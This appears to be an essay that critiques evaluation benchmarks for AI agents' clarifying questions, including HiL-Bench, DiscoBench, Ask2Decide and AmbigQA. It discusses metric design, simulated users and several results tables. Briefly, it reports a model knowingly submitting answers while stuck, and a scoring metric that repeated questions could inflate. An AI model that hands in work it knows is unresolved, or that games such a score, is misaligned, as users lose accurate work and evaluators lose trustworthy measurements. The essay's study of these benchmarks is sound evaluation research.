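HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. In half of them, taken from SWE-Bench Pro, the agent has to change a software project. In the other half, taken from BIRD, it has to write a database query. Annotators hid or altered information in each task to create three to five *blockers*, gaps that stop the agent from finishing correctly. There are 1,131 blockers in total. Of these, 42% are missing information, such as the definition of "quick" in a query about "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as "countries in the Middle East", where users draw the boundary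 differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California that names schools in the south.

Each blocker had to be realistic, essential to the task and impossible to guess. It also needed one exact resolution that appeared nowhere in the files and did not reveal another blocker. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without help, and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time with all the missing information.

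The agent can ask questions through a tool named ask_human. The language model Llama 3.3 70B compares each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored resolution; otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Measured against human labels, this judge had a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%, so it wrongly rejected about one valid question in eleven.

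The main measure, Ask-F1, is the F1 (the harmonic mean) of two quantities:

question precision = questions that target a blocker / all questions

blocker recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, about 14.5%. A simple average of precision and recall would be 44%.

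The next table gives the main results, with every column except the last in percent. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Passed, full information | Passed with ask_human | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database queries* | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 | 1.7 |
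| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 4.5 |
| *Software* | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 4.7 |

(The paper's running text puts the best pass rates with ask_human at 38% and 12%, slightly different from the 39.3% and 9.4% here.)

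All four models lost most of their success when they had to find the gaps themselves. The GPT models asked so rarely that better wording could not have made up for it. A database task has four blockers on average, so an agent that asks one question per task can resolve at most a quarter of them. Gemini found more gaps on these tasks, but nearly two thirds of its questions did not address one. On the paper's later leaderboard, which covers ten models over both domains, GPT-5.5 leads with an Ask-F1 of 53% and a pass rate of 29%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 42% and 27%.

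One experiment supports letting gaps emerge during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the database request and ask_human but couldn't inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A test that checks only for questions asked before the work starts would miss most of what the model asked here.

The explanations of how each model fails rest on less evidence. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", the model recognized it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. The paper's appendix shows that this was nine of 20 runs on database tasks, and that the ask_human tool was switched off in all 20, so Claude could not have asked. With the tool switched on, it was eight of 20 (40%).

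### What Ask-F1 leaves out

Every HiL-Bench task contains blockers, so the benchmark fills only the upper row of the two-by-two table. Precision lowers the score for irrelevant questions, but only on tasks where the agent had something to ask. Two agents that behave identically on these 300 tasks get the same Ask-F1, even if one works silently when a request is complete and the other interrupts its user five times to confirm details. Trinh and colleagues already have the controls they need, because each task exists in a version with all the missing information restored. They report how often models passed these versions, but not how many questions models would ask on them if ask_human were available.

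The formula also doesn't penalize repeated questions, because it counts every question that targets a blocker as relevant. Suppose the agent with 50 questions resolves four of the five blockers and uses the other 46 questions to repeat one of the four. Its precision is 100% and its Ask-F1 is 88.9%, although the user gets as many questions as in the 14.5% case. Computing precision as the number of blockers resolved divided by the number of questions would fix this.

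The tested models don't seem to have benefited from the gap in the formula. If none of their relevant questions were repeats, recall should equal questions per task times precision, divided by the average number of blockers. The two values match to within about half a percentage point in all eight rows of the table. The gap would matter more if developers trained models directly on the formula. Trinh and colleagues avoided this in their own training by deducting 0.1 points for a repeated question.

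Grouped questions have the opposite problem, because the judge matches each question to at most one blocker. An agent that asks about three gaps in a single message gets only one resolution and has to ask again, even though a busy user would usually prefer one interruption to three.

F1 also sets the same trade-off between missed and needless questions whether the gap concerns a column heading or the deletion of customer records. If no question repeats another, Ask-F1 is twice the number of hits divided by the total number of questions and blockers. One more question therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of hitting a blocker exceeds half the current Ask-F1. For an agent scoring 80%, that chance must be above 40%, whereas for an agent scoring 20% it need only be above 10%.

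In the software results, GPT-5.3-Codex has a higher Ask-F1 than Claude Opus 4.6, 33.2% against 29.9%. However, Claude resolved about 1.23 blockers per task with 4.7 questions, while Codex resolved 0.83 with 1.5, so Claude asked 3.2 more questions to resolve 0.40 more blockers. Claude's behavior is better only if a question burdens the user less than an eighth as much as resolving a blocker helps.

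Finally, Ask-F1 rewards partial success that has no value to the user. An agent that asks one perfect question per task and guesses the rest would have 100% precision, 26.5% recall and an Ask-F1 of about 42%, the same as Claude Opus 4.7, while leaving at least two blockers unresolved in every task. This agent's score would be a useful third reference line for HiL-Bench.

On the public leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Scale AI acknowledges that pass rate and Ask-F1 can diverge. GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both pass about 20% of tasks, but GLM's Ask-F1 is 30% and Gemini's is 43%. Scale AI explains that GLM asks fewer questions and makes better use of the replies. However, GLM can't have asked fewer questions, because its recall of 42% and precision of 23% imply nearly seven per task, compared with fewer than five for Gemini.

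According to the HiL-Bench leaderboard page, the instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't resolve something from the files. The scores describe behavior under this instruction, and a different one might change the ranking, since the wording strongly affected the models in Ambig-SWE.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions. They gave Qwen3 32B a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. Elfeki and colleagues report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and that training on one domain also improved results in the other. The test sets had only 30 tasks per domain. All the training tasks contained blockers, and in a task with four blockers,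 asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of being relevant. The training therefore gave the model no incentive to learn when not to ask, and nobody has reported how it behaves on tasks without blockers.

### Scoring under a fixed budget of questions

Trinh and colleagues' claim that no earlier metric penalized over-asking is too strong. Ambig-SWE reports the share of complete issues on which each model asked a question. ClarifyMT-Bench marks a question as wrong when the model should have answered. In 2025, Berant and colleagues deducted points for every question. HiL-Bench adds a score for individual questions in long tasks that contain several independent gaps, most of which the agent discovers only while working.

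Zhang and Choi limited questions before any of these, in November 2023, by scoring models under a fixed budget. The evaluator sets a budget of b%, and the model gives every item a number predicting how much clarification will help. The b% of items with the highest numbers receive a clarifying question and its reply, and the model answers the rest directly. The score is its performance on the whole set. Zhang and Choi chose this over labeling each item as needing a question or not, because that depends on the stakes and on the user's patience.

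Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 requests right without asking questions and 90 right if it asks about all of them. If it may ask about only 10, choosing them at random would raise its score to 63 on average, a tenth of the possible gain. Choosing perfectly would raise it to 70, a third of the gain. A model can't benefit from always asking under this method, because the evaluator sets the number of questions and the model chooses only which requests to ask about.

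Zhang and Choi adapted the idea from selective prediction, in which a system withholds its least certain answers or passes them to a person. But uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask a clarifying question. If a model has no information about who won an award, learning which year the user meant won't help. Their method, Intent-Sim, therefore estimates how much users' replies to a clarifying question would vary. The model writes the question, then generates ten replies that users might give. A second model groups replies with the same meaning. If the ten replies fall into several groups, the request is probably ambiguous and gets a high score.

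The paper tested Intent-Sim on six combinations of model and task, using GPT-3 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. The table shows the percentage of the possible gain that Intent-Sim achieved. Choosing at random would achieve 10%, 20% and 30%.

| Task and model | Budget 10% | Budget 20% | Budget 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, GPT-3 | 13 | 21 | 24 |
| Sentence pairs, LLaMA-2 7B | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| Sentence pairs, LLaMA-2 13B | 14 | 23 | 32 |
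| Factual questions, GPT-3 | 17 | 29 | 49 |
| Factual questions, LLaMA-2 7B | 6 | 19 | 26 |
| Factual questions, LLaMA-2 13B | 11 | 17 | 37 |

Zhang and Choi write that the method beat random choice under every budget, but 6 of the 18 results in their table are below random choice. They also write that it can double the gain at a budget of 10%, which the table supports in one combination out of six. They also measured how well the numbers separate items that clarification improves from items it doesn't. The best result was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models are long obsolete, and the lasting contribution is the method of scoring.

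Luo and colleagues later applied Intent-Sim to two small models in ClarifyMT-Bench, where it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 71.2% to 61.6% and raised that of Qwen 2.5 7B only from 57.9% to 59.5%. Both results are below the 66.7% that a model would get by always asking. The comparison is a little unfair, because Intent-Sim estimates the ambiguity of a request, while the correct action in the benchmark also depends on how cooperative the user is. Luo and colleagues' own system reached about 88% on both models. It has a component that guesses which of the six kinds of user is speaking, and in this benchmark the kind of user determines the correct action.

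Berant et al. and Dong et al. replaced the budget with a penalty for each question. This tests whether the model asks the right number of questions, which a budget can't test because the evaluator sets that number in advance. A budget also requires the model to rank all the items before it asks about any, while a real assistant receives requests one at a time.

The idea is still useful for models that don't report a number for each item. An evaluator can count how often the model asked and compare its scores with those of a policy that asks equally often but at random, so that any difference comes from which items the model asks about. The selective model from the beginning of this section asks on 35% of a test set in which half the items are ambiguous. Its F1 is 0.71 and its balanced accuracy is 0.75, whereas asking at random at that rate would give 0.41 and 0.5.

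## Scoring what a question achieves

Ask-F1 credits a question that targets a real gap, whether or not the agent then does the job correctly. To measure what the question achieves, the evaluator has to let the conversation continue. The simulated user replies, the agent finishes the job, and the evaluator grades the result against the reading the simulated user intended.

For the customer list, this takes two runs. The simulated user wants different spellings merged in the first run and only identical rows removed in the second. A model that asks "Do different spellings count?" should return three rows in the first run and five in the second. If it returns three rows in both, it asked the right question but ignored the reply, and a test with only the first run would still give it full marks.

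The final score still mixes the value of the question with the model's general skill. Two comparison runs separate them: one in which the model can't ask, and one in which the instruction already states the reading. The share of the loss that asking recovers is then:

recovered share = (score with replies − score without replies) / (score with full instruction − score without replies)

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made all three measurements in *LHAW*. They deleted one or two pieces of information from each of a set of complete agent tasks and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. On MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require an agent to operate other software, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the complete tasks in at least one of three attempts. With one piece missing, it solved 60.5% without access to the user and 73.7% with access, so asking recovered a third of the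 loss. With two pieces missing, it solved 38.7% without access and 80.6% with access, so asking recovered 68% of the loss.

These percentages are consistent with groups of 38 and 62 tasks, so the smaller gain amounts to only five tasks. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user has more to contribute when more is missing. That can't be the whole explanation, because Opus also ended with a higher score when two pieces were missing. Perhaps an instruction missing two pieces is easier to recognize as incomplete. The 100% is also slightly inflated, because the list included only tasks that Opus and two other models had already solved.

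### Rating a question before the reply

Developers often train models on human ratings of single messages. An annotator reads the conversation so far and ranks several possible next messages. In the customer example, one candidate is a finished list of three rows and another is a question about spelling. The question contains no list, so an annotator who had the three-row result in mind will prefer the finished list. If 80% of annotators had that result in mind, guessing wins most comparisons, although asking would have led to the right list for every annotator.

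Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so rarely ask. They postpone the rating until after the reply. For each factual question, they create one simulated user per correct answer in the dataset. Each user replies to the clarifying question, and the model then answers. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who got the answer they wanted. A direct answer's score is the share of users whose answer it matches. If the two tie, the direct answer wins, which acts as a very small penalty for asking.

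They trained three small models on AmbigQA and a related set of questions. The table gives the F1 score, in percent, between the models' answers and the correct ones on the AmbigQA test questions.

| Policy | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, trained on single-turn ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
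| Always ask, trained on results after the reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choose whether to ask, trained on results | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Rating questions after the reply beat single-turn rating by 4.4 to 5.6 points. For Llama 3, training on single-turn ratings made the questions slightly worse than no preference training. Both methods ranked clarifying questions only against other clarifying questions, so the comparison shows that later ratings pick out better questions. It doesn't test whether single-turn ratings discourage asking, though the argument that they do is convincing on its own.

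The models that could choose whether to ask a clarifying question did so on 56–61% of the test questions and scored 3 to 4 points higher than models that always answered. It is less clear how well they chose when to ask. Llama 2's choices agreed with AmbigQA's labels of ambiguous and clear questions 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. Its F1 was 24.3, compared with 23.4 for random asking.

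### How the simulated user replies

Scores based on later turns depend on how the simulated user replies, so a badly designed one can make poor questions look useful or good ones look pointless. The table lists common failures, with the customer list as the example, and the signs an evaluator can look for.

| Failure | Example | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a valid question | Asked whether a shared phone number means the same customer, it replies "irrelevant question" | People who read the rejected questions find many of them reasonable |
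| Leaks the result | "Keep Anna, Thomas and Priya." | Asking also raises scores on clear control items |
| Volunteers facts | Asked about the file format, it explains that spellings should be merged | Empty questions such as "Anything else?" help as much as precise ones |
| Invents wishes | It asks for a sorted list, which no reading requires | The same question brings different facts in repeated runs |
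| Answers part of a message | It replies about spelling and ignores a question about phone numbers | Models repeat the unanswered part in their next message |
| Accepts anything | It approves the five-row list although it wanted three rows | It accepts results that the answer key marks wrong |

Fixed replies, such as those in HiL-Bench, prevent most leaks and inventions, but they are prone to the first failure in the table because nobody can foresee every sensible question. Free replies handle unexpected questions better but allow the next three failures. A workable compromise is to let a model phrase the reply while a program limits the facts it may use. Pu and colleagues limit their model to the deleted information, and it answers any other question by telling the agent to use its best judgment.

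Leaks are hard to filter out by searching for forbidden words. Zhang and colleagues discarded every reply that contained the target answer and counted the attempt as wrong, yet asking helped about as much on clear questions as on ambiguous ones. Llama 2's F1 rose from 25.4 to 38.3 on clear questions and from 16.8 to 28.2 on ambiguous ones. The other two models also gained between 11 and 15 points on clear questions.

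Zhang and colleagues read this as evidence that clarifying questions help a model recall the right answer. It seems at least as likely that their simulated user leaked the answer, which it knew and a real person asking a factual question doesn't. If a model asks "Do you mean the British author or the American one?" about a book with a single author, a simulated user can reveal the author's nationality by replying "the British one", even without naming the author. The comparison between two training methods on ambiguous questions is more reliable because both used the same simulated user, but the measured gain over direct answers is probably too high.

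A message that bundles several questions needs its own scoring rule. Pu, Lee and Denton (2026), in their summary of *LHAW*, list compound questions as one way clarification fails, even though grouping questions reduces interruptions. The simplest fair rule is to split the message into its separate questions, answer each one, and count messages and questions separately.

A simulated user can also be more helpful than a real one. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people played the user in 79 conversations with a planning agent. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would correct it. A language model with the same notes and an ordinary prompt left out that fact in only 7% of such replies. Its messages were also longer, averaging 35 characters compared with 24 for the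 people.

They then built a simulated user that imitates these habits. A program first picks a type of reaction at random, such as a bare rejection, with each type weighted by how often people used it. One call to a language model then selects the relevant facts, and a second phrases them at a realistic length. The new simulated user withheld the correcting fact in 48% of replies. In a separate check, about 1.1% of its answers were wrong or invented, while the ordinary simulated user made no such errors.

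More cooperative replies did not raise every score. The agent's first plan was impossible to carry out in 48.5% of cases with the ordinary simulated user and 32.9% with people. After corrections, the rates were 6.1% with the simulated user and 7.6% with people. An evaluator therefore can't adjust for an unrealistic user by subtracting a fixed amount, and should rerun at least part of the test with people or a second simulated user.

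### DiscoBench: more questions, few more correct answers

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines clarifying questions asked during long web searches. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 tasks, written mainly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguous points in total. Each task is a chain of steps, and at each step the agent can search, ask a question or answer.

One task begins with a game by the studio Pathea that "won an award". Two Pathea games fit, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. If the agent asks which one, the simulated user replies that the game won a bronze prize at a particular awards show, which points to *Sandrock*. The later steps ask about that game's predecessor, the predecessor's publisher and another of the publisher's games, so an agent that starts with the wrong game goes on to search for the wrong things.

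Tao and colleagues count an ambiguous step as detected only if the agent asks about the right point. They compute an F1 score from these detections and from needless questions on clear steps, and report it next to the share of tasks with a correct final answer. They ran each model with and without a hint about ambiguity. The table shows six of the ten models that have results for both conditions, then the average of all ten.

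| Model | Detection F1 | F1 with hint | Questions per task | With hint | Correct tasks | With hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 61.9 | 73.9 | 0.84 | 1.40 | 43.1% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.5 | 75.6 | 0.81 | 1.40 | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9 | 68.9 | 0.58 | 1.05 | 39.8% | 38.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44.2 | 69.8 | 0.49 | 1.19 | 28.4% | 38.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 39.6 | 52.4 | 0.61 | 1.10 | 16.1% | 15.2% |
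| Qwen3.6 Max | 16.0 | 51.8 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 12.3% | 14.6% |
| Average of ten | 45.3 | 64.9 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 28.6% | 33.7% |

The hint raised detection F1 by almost 20 points and correct answers by only 5. It told the agents that the questions usually hid proper names on purpose, and that asking was the correct action whenever several candidates fitted. Even the version without the hint told them to ask if a search left the answer uncertain. In both versions, then, the agents had more encouragement to ask than an ordinary user would give.

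Lucky guesses explain part of the difference between the two gains. Any guess at an ambiguous step counts as a failure of detection, but an agent that guesses right still moves on to the next step. On 146 ambiguous steps that nine models all reached, agents that guessed after at most three searches were right 56.5% of the time, and agents that searched and then asked were right 93.4% of the time. So replacing a guess with a question always changes the detection score, but it changes the outcome of the step less than half the time.

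Many tasks were also too hard for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. When Tao and colleagues tested five of the models on clear versions of the questions, the models averaged 63%. On the ambiguous versions, the same five averaged 30% without the hint and 36% with it, so the hint recovered about a fifth of the points they lost to ambiguity. MiniMax solved only 42.9% of the clear versions, so asking better clarifying questions could not by itself have given it a high score.

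Agents that made more than three searches and then guessed were right 51.9% of the time, slightly less often than those that guessed sooner. Tao and colleagues conclude that such agents notice several candidates and are in doubt, but don't ask. This is plausible, but agents also search longer on harder steps, which would lower their success even if the extra searches did no harm. For two of the nine models the difference was under two points, and for MiniMax the agents that searched more before guessing were right more often.

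A question-quality score can mislead when a model rarely asks questions. Qwen has the highest such score in the study, with 94.7% of its questions on target. But it asked only 0.07 questions per task, or about 15 in the whole benchmark, probably where the ambiguity was most obvious.

The simulated user in DiscoBench reveals more than a person could. It is prompted to reply that there should be no ambiguity when the agent asks about a clear step. It also confirms each correct step and ends the task at the first wrong answer, so agents never carry an unnoticed mistake into later steps, although that danger was the reason for building the benchmark. The same model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the user and judges the steps, so if it mistakes an irrelevant question for a good one, it both gives the agent the clue and records a success.

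### Ask2Decide: questions that change the decision

DiscoBench specifies in advance which gaps matter, whereas Ask2Decide, a benchmark by Tang, Fan and colleagues, computes which ones do. Its 43 tasks involve planning routes, shifts and production. The agent receives a request and some records, while the simulated user knows facts missing from both, such as a driver's new deadline. Because each task is a mathematical optimization problem, a solver can find the best plan with and without each fact.

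A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of a missing fact is its *regret*, the loss that even the safest plan risks when the agent doesn't know whether the fact is true:

regret = the minimum, over all plans, of the larger of two losses: the loss if the fact is true and the loss if it is false

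Suppose the shortest delivery plan is 100 km, or 120 km if one driver has to be back by 10:00. The 100 km plan would miss that deadline, so it risks a loss of 1. The 120 km plan works either way and is at worst 20% too long, so the regret is 0.2. Suppose another driver has to be back by 10:40 but would return at 10:10 anyway. The same plan is best with or without this deadline, so the regret is 0. Regret needs no probabilities, unlike the value-of-information formula. This avoids a source of error but gives an unlikely fact as much weight as a likely one.

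A fact can make the outcome worse without being worth asking about. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the price has a regret of 0. Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In one transport task, a 25-minute limit on rides has a regret of 0 when the agent knows only the records, and 0.141 when it knows all the other facts. The benchmark computes regret under both conditions.

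Ask2Decide has 235 hidden facts, of which 131 change the best plan. Another 95 are *twins*, which have the same form as a plan-changing fact but concern a different object and have a regret of 0 under both calculations. For example, the 10:40 deadline is a twin of the 10:00 one. Twins serve as controls for individual questions, because an agent that asks about everything will learn plan-changing facts and twins equally often, while one that works out what its plan depends on should learn more of the plan-changing facts.

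The main score is the loss of the agent's first plan. If the user rejects that plan, the agent can revise it twice, but by then it knows from the rejection that something is wrong. For comparison, the agent also solves each task with every fact stated at the start. The last two columns of the table show the share of facts the agent asked about before its first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss, all facts given | Loss, first plan | Loss, final plan | Facts that matter | Twins |
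|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 2% | 0% |

All four models planned much better when they had the facts. When they had to ask, between 58% and 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out. The first plan has to be scored separately from the final one because rejections can also improve a plan. GLM hardly asked anything, yet rejections cut its loss from 0.98 to 0.62. The other three models' losses differed widely on the first plan but were almost equal on the final one.

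The models only slightly preferred the facts that mattered, and this preference nearly vanished on the 17 large tasks in which the solver could prove which plan was best. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, and the simulated user told it 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins. The study used one run per model and task, so small differences between models mean little, but the low shares of useful facts are hard to attribute to chance.

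The simulated user answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "Any other constraints?" gets no information. This rule stops an agent from collecting every fact with one general question, but it also makes the tasks harder than some real ones. A real dispatcher asked that question might well mention the 10:00 deadline, and the agent often has no sign that the deadline in its records is out of date. The human participants followed the same rule, so the recordings don't show how people would have replied without it. The failure rates therefore apply to users who volunteer little.

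Expected information gain would reward a question about a twin, so a model trained on it could learn to ask about every driver's deadline. Tang, Fan and colleagues cite a study of the game Battleship in which asking questions with high expected information gain did not by itself improve play. They propose ranking questions by regret instead, but have not tested an agent that does this.

### When the reply arrives

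A useful fact can come too late to help, as when an agent learns that only identical rows count as duplicates after it has merged the Okafors in a live database. Gulati and colleagues measured this effect without letting the agent decide whether to ask. They used 84 of the incomplete tasks from LHAW and inserted the missing information as a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. In two further conditions, the agent had the information from the start or never received it.

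The next table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means the instruction left out what to produce, and "input" means it left out which data or file to use. TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of software repairs.

| Tasks and missing information | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
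| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal helped almost as much after 10% of the work as at the start, but didn't help after 70%. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so a wrong start uses up much of the run. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same kind of information still raised success from 46% to 71% when it came after 90% of the work. How quickly a reply becomes less useful seems to depend on how easily the agent can redo its work, as well as on what information is missing.

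The study's full results don't support the claim in its abstract that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. They contain 22 averages for information that arrived after 70% or 90% of the work, including averages for two kinds of missing information that the table leaves out. Twelve are higher than the result for never receiving the information, four are equal and six are lower. All eight averages on SWE-Bench Pro are higher. The groups are also small, and in one of them, agents that had the information from the start did worse than agents that received it at 90%, which can only be noise.

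Agents wasted more work when information arrived later. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0% when the information arrived 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% when it arrived 90% of the way through. This somewhat overstates the waste, since some of the extra actions were useful exploration. A test that grades only the final result does not measure this waste, so the evaluator should also record how many actions the agent took before the reply.

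In separate sessions on TheAgentCompany, agents could ask questions whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked its first question after 43% of the work on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 50%. Gulati and colleagues call this severely late for asking about a missing goal. But their evidence for an early deadline comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, the timing of goal information made no clear difference. An evaluator who wants to penalize late questions should first run the insertion experiment on the same tasks.

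### Gain per question

Even a timely question with a useful reply has a downside, so Pu and colleagues divide the improvement from asking by the number of questions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on this measure. GPT-5.2 asked far more often and gained less from each question, but Pu, Lee and Denton found that it was the model that recovered its full score on the software tasks.

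Dividing the gain in success rate by the number of questions favors agents that stop early. Suppose one agent asks one question and raises its success rate by 20 points, while another asks three and raises it by 45. The first gains 20 points per question and the second only 15. But the second agent's two extra questions added 25 points, or 12.5 each, so its behavior is better whenever the appropriate penalty for a question is less than 12.5 points. Subtracting that penalty from the final score for each question gives the right ranking.

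Pu, Lee and Denton also told agents how busy the simulated user was, from a readily available supervisor to an executive with little time. When the user was busier, the agents asked fewer questions and gained more from each. This is an easy way to test whether a model takes the user's time into account, since only the description of the user has to change.

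## Scoring answers that cover several readings

A busy user who doesn't want questions may still welcome one reply that contains both customer lists. To score such a reply, the evaluator matches its results to the readings in the key and then decides how much credit to give for the matches.

### Matching results to readings

The evaluator pairs each result with at most one reading, and each reading with at most one result. Recall is again the share of keyed readings that have a match, and precision the share of results that have one. A third score shows how often a model finds every reading:

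full coverage = ambiguous items with a recall of 1 / all ambiguous items

The table applies all three scores to the customer list.

| Response | Recall | Precision | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-row list and three-row list | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Both lists, and a third with only Priya Nair | 1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Five-row list only | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Three-row list twice, under different headings | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

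Average recall doesn't show full coverage, the share of items on which a model finds every reading. A model that always gives one correct answer to two-reading items has an average recall of 50% and a full coverage of 0%. A model that finds both readings on half the items and neither on the rest also has an average recall of 50%, but its full coverage is 50%. Evaluators should report average recall and full coverage, along with the recall from always giving one correct answer as a baseline.

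Text answers often match the keyed answers only in part, so the choice of pairs affects the score. Suppose answer A has a similarity of 0.8 to the first keyed answer and 0.7 to the second, while answer B has similarities of 0.6 and 0.1. Pairing A with the first and B with the second gives a total of 0.9 and a recall of 0.45. Pairing A with the second and B with the first gives a total of 1.3 and a recall of 0.65. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total.

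### How AmbigQA and ASQA score coverage

AmbigQA introduced these measures. Each response is a list of pairs, and each pair has an answer and a rewritten question that the answer fits. Min and colleagues give a pair 0 if its answer is not in the answer key. If the answer is in the key, the pair gets 1 in the simplest version of the measure. In other versions, it gets a score for how similar its rewritten question is to the one in the key. Precision is the total credit divided by the number of pairs in the response, and recall is the total credit divided by the number of pairs in the key.

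One similarity measure compares only the words that a rewrite adds to or removes from the original question. For "Who made the play The Crucible?", the reference rewrite changes "made" to "wrote". A model that adds "in 2012" instead scores zero, even though the two rewrites are mostly identical. This rule is sensible because the changed words tell the user which reading an answer belongs to.

However, Min and colleagues' formula, as written, lets two pairs count as correct for the same keyed answer. If a question has two correct answers, one of which is Michael Jordan, a model that lists "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan" gets a precision and recall of 1 without finding the other answer. Such cases may be rare because the task requires distinct answers, but one-to-one matching would prevent this double counting.

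The key can also be incomplete. When Min and colleagues scored two annotators' answers against each other, F1 was only 60.8%. A later validation step improved the key, and on a sample of 50 validated questions, their own agreement with the workers was 89.0%. So some answers that lower a model's precision are probably valid readings that the annotators missed. A person should check a sample of the unmatched answers before the evaluator treats them as mistakes.

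ASQA answers are paragraphs instead of lists, so there are no separate results to count. Stelmakh and colleagues use two coverage scores. The first is the share of answers in the key that appear word for word in the paragraph. For the second, called Disambig-F1, a reading-comprehension model receives the paragraph and a clear version of the question for each reading, and tries to extract the right answer. For the customer list, it would have to find how many rows remain if different spellings count. A reply of "3 or 5 rows" gets full marks on the first score because it contains both numbers, but it gives the model no basis for choosing between them.

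Both scores measure recall, so long answers have an advantage. Unedited Wikipedia passages averaging 197 words contained 45.0% of the keyed answers, compared with 33.6% for 63-word summaries by a small language model. But human judges slightly preferred the summaries, giving them 41.1% of the available points in paired comparisons and the passages 37.8%. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore combine Disambig-F1 with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with human-written answers and so penalizes padding. The overall score is the square root of the product of the two.

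Annotators who were given the list of readings included 98.4% of the answers in the key, while those who had only the question and a search engine included 51.8%. A model with 50% recall on such questions may therefore be doing about as well as a person who searches for the answer.

Entity-Answer Recall, one of the measures in *CORG* (2025), also checks that a response connects answers to readings. It multiplies the share of a reading's description that appears in the response by the share of its answer that appears. The response "3 or 5 rows" would score 0 because it describes neither reading. But if the program searches the whole response for both parts, a model that swaps the labels of the two customer lists would still get full marks. Comparing each list with the key entry under its own label avoids this error.

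### Training a model to list readings

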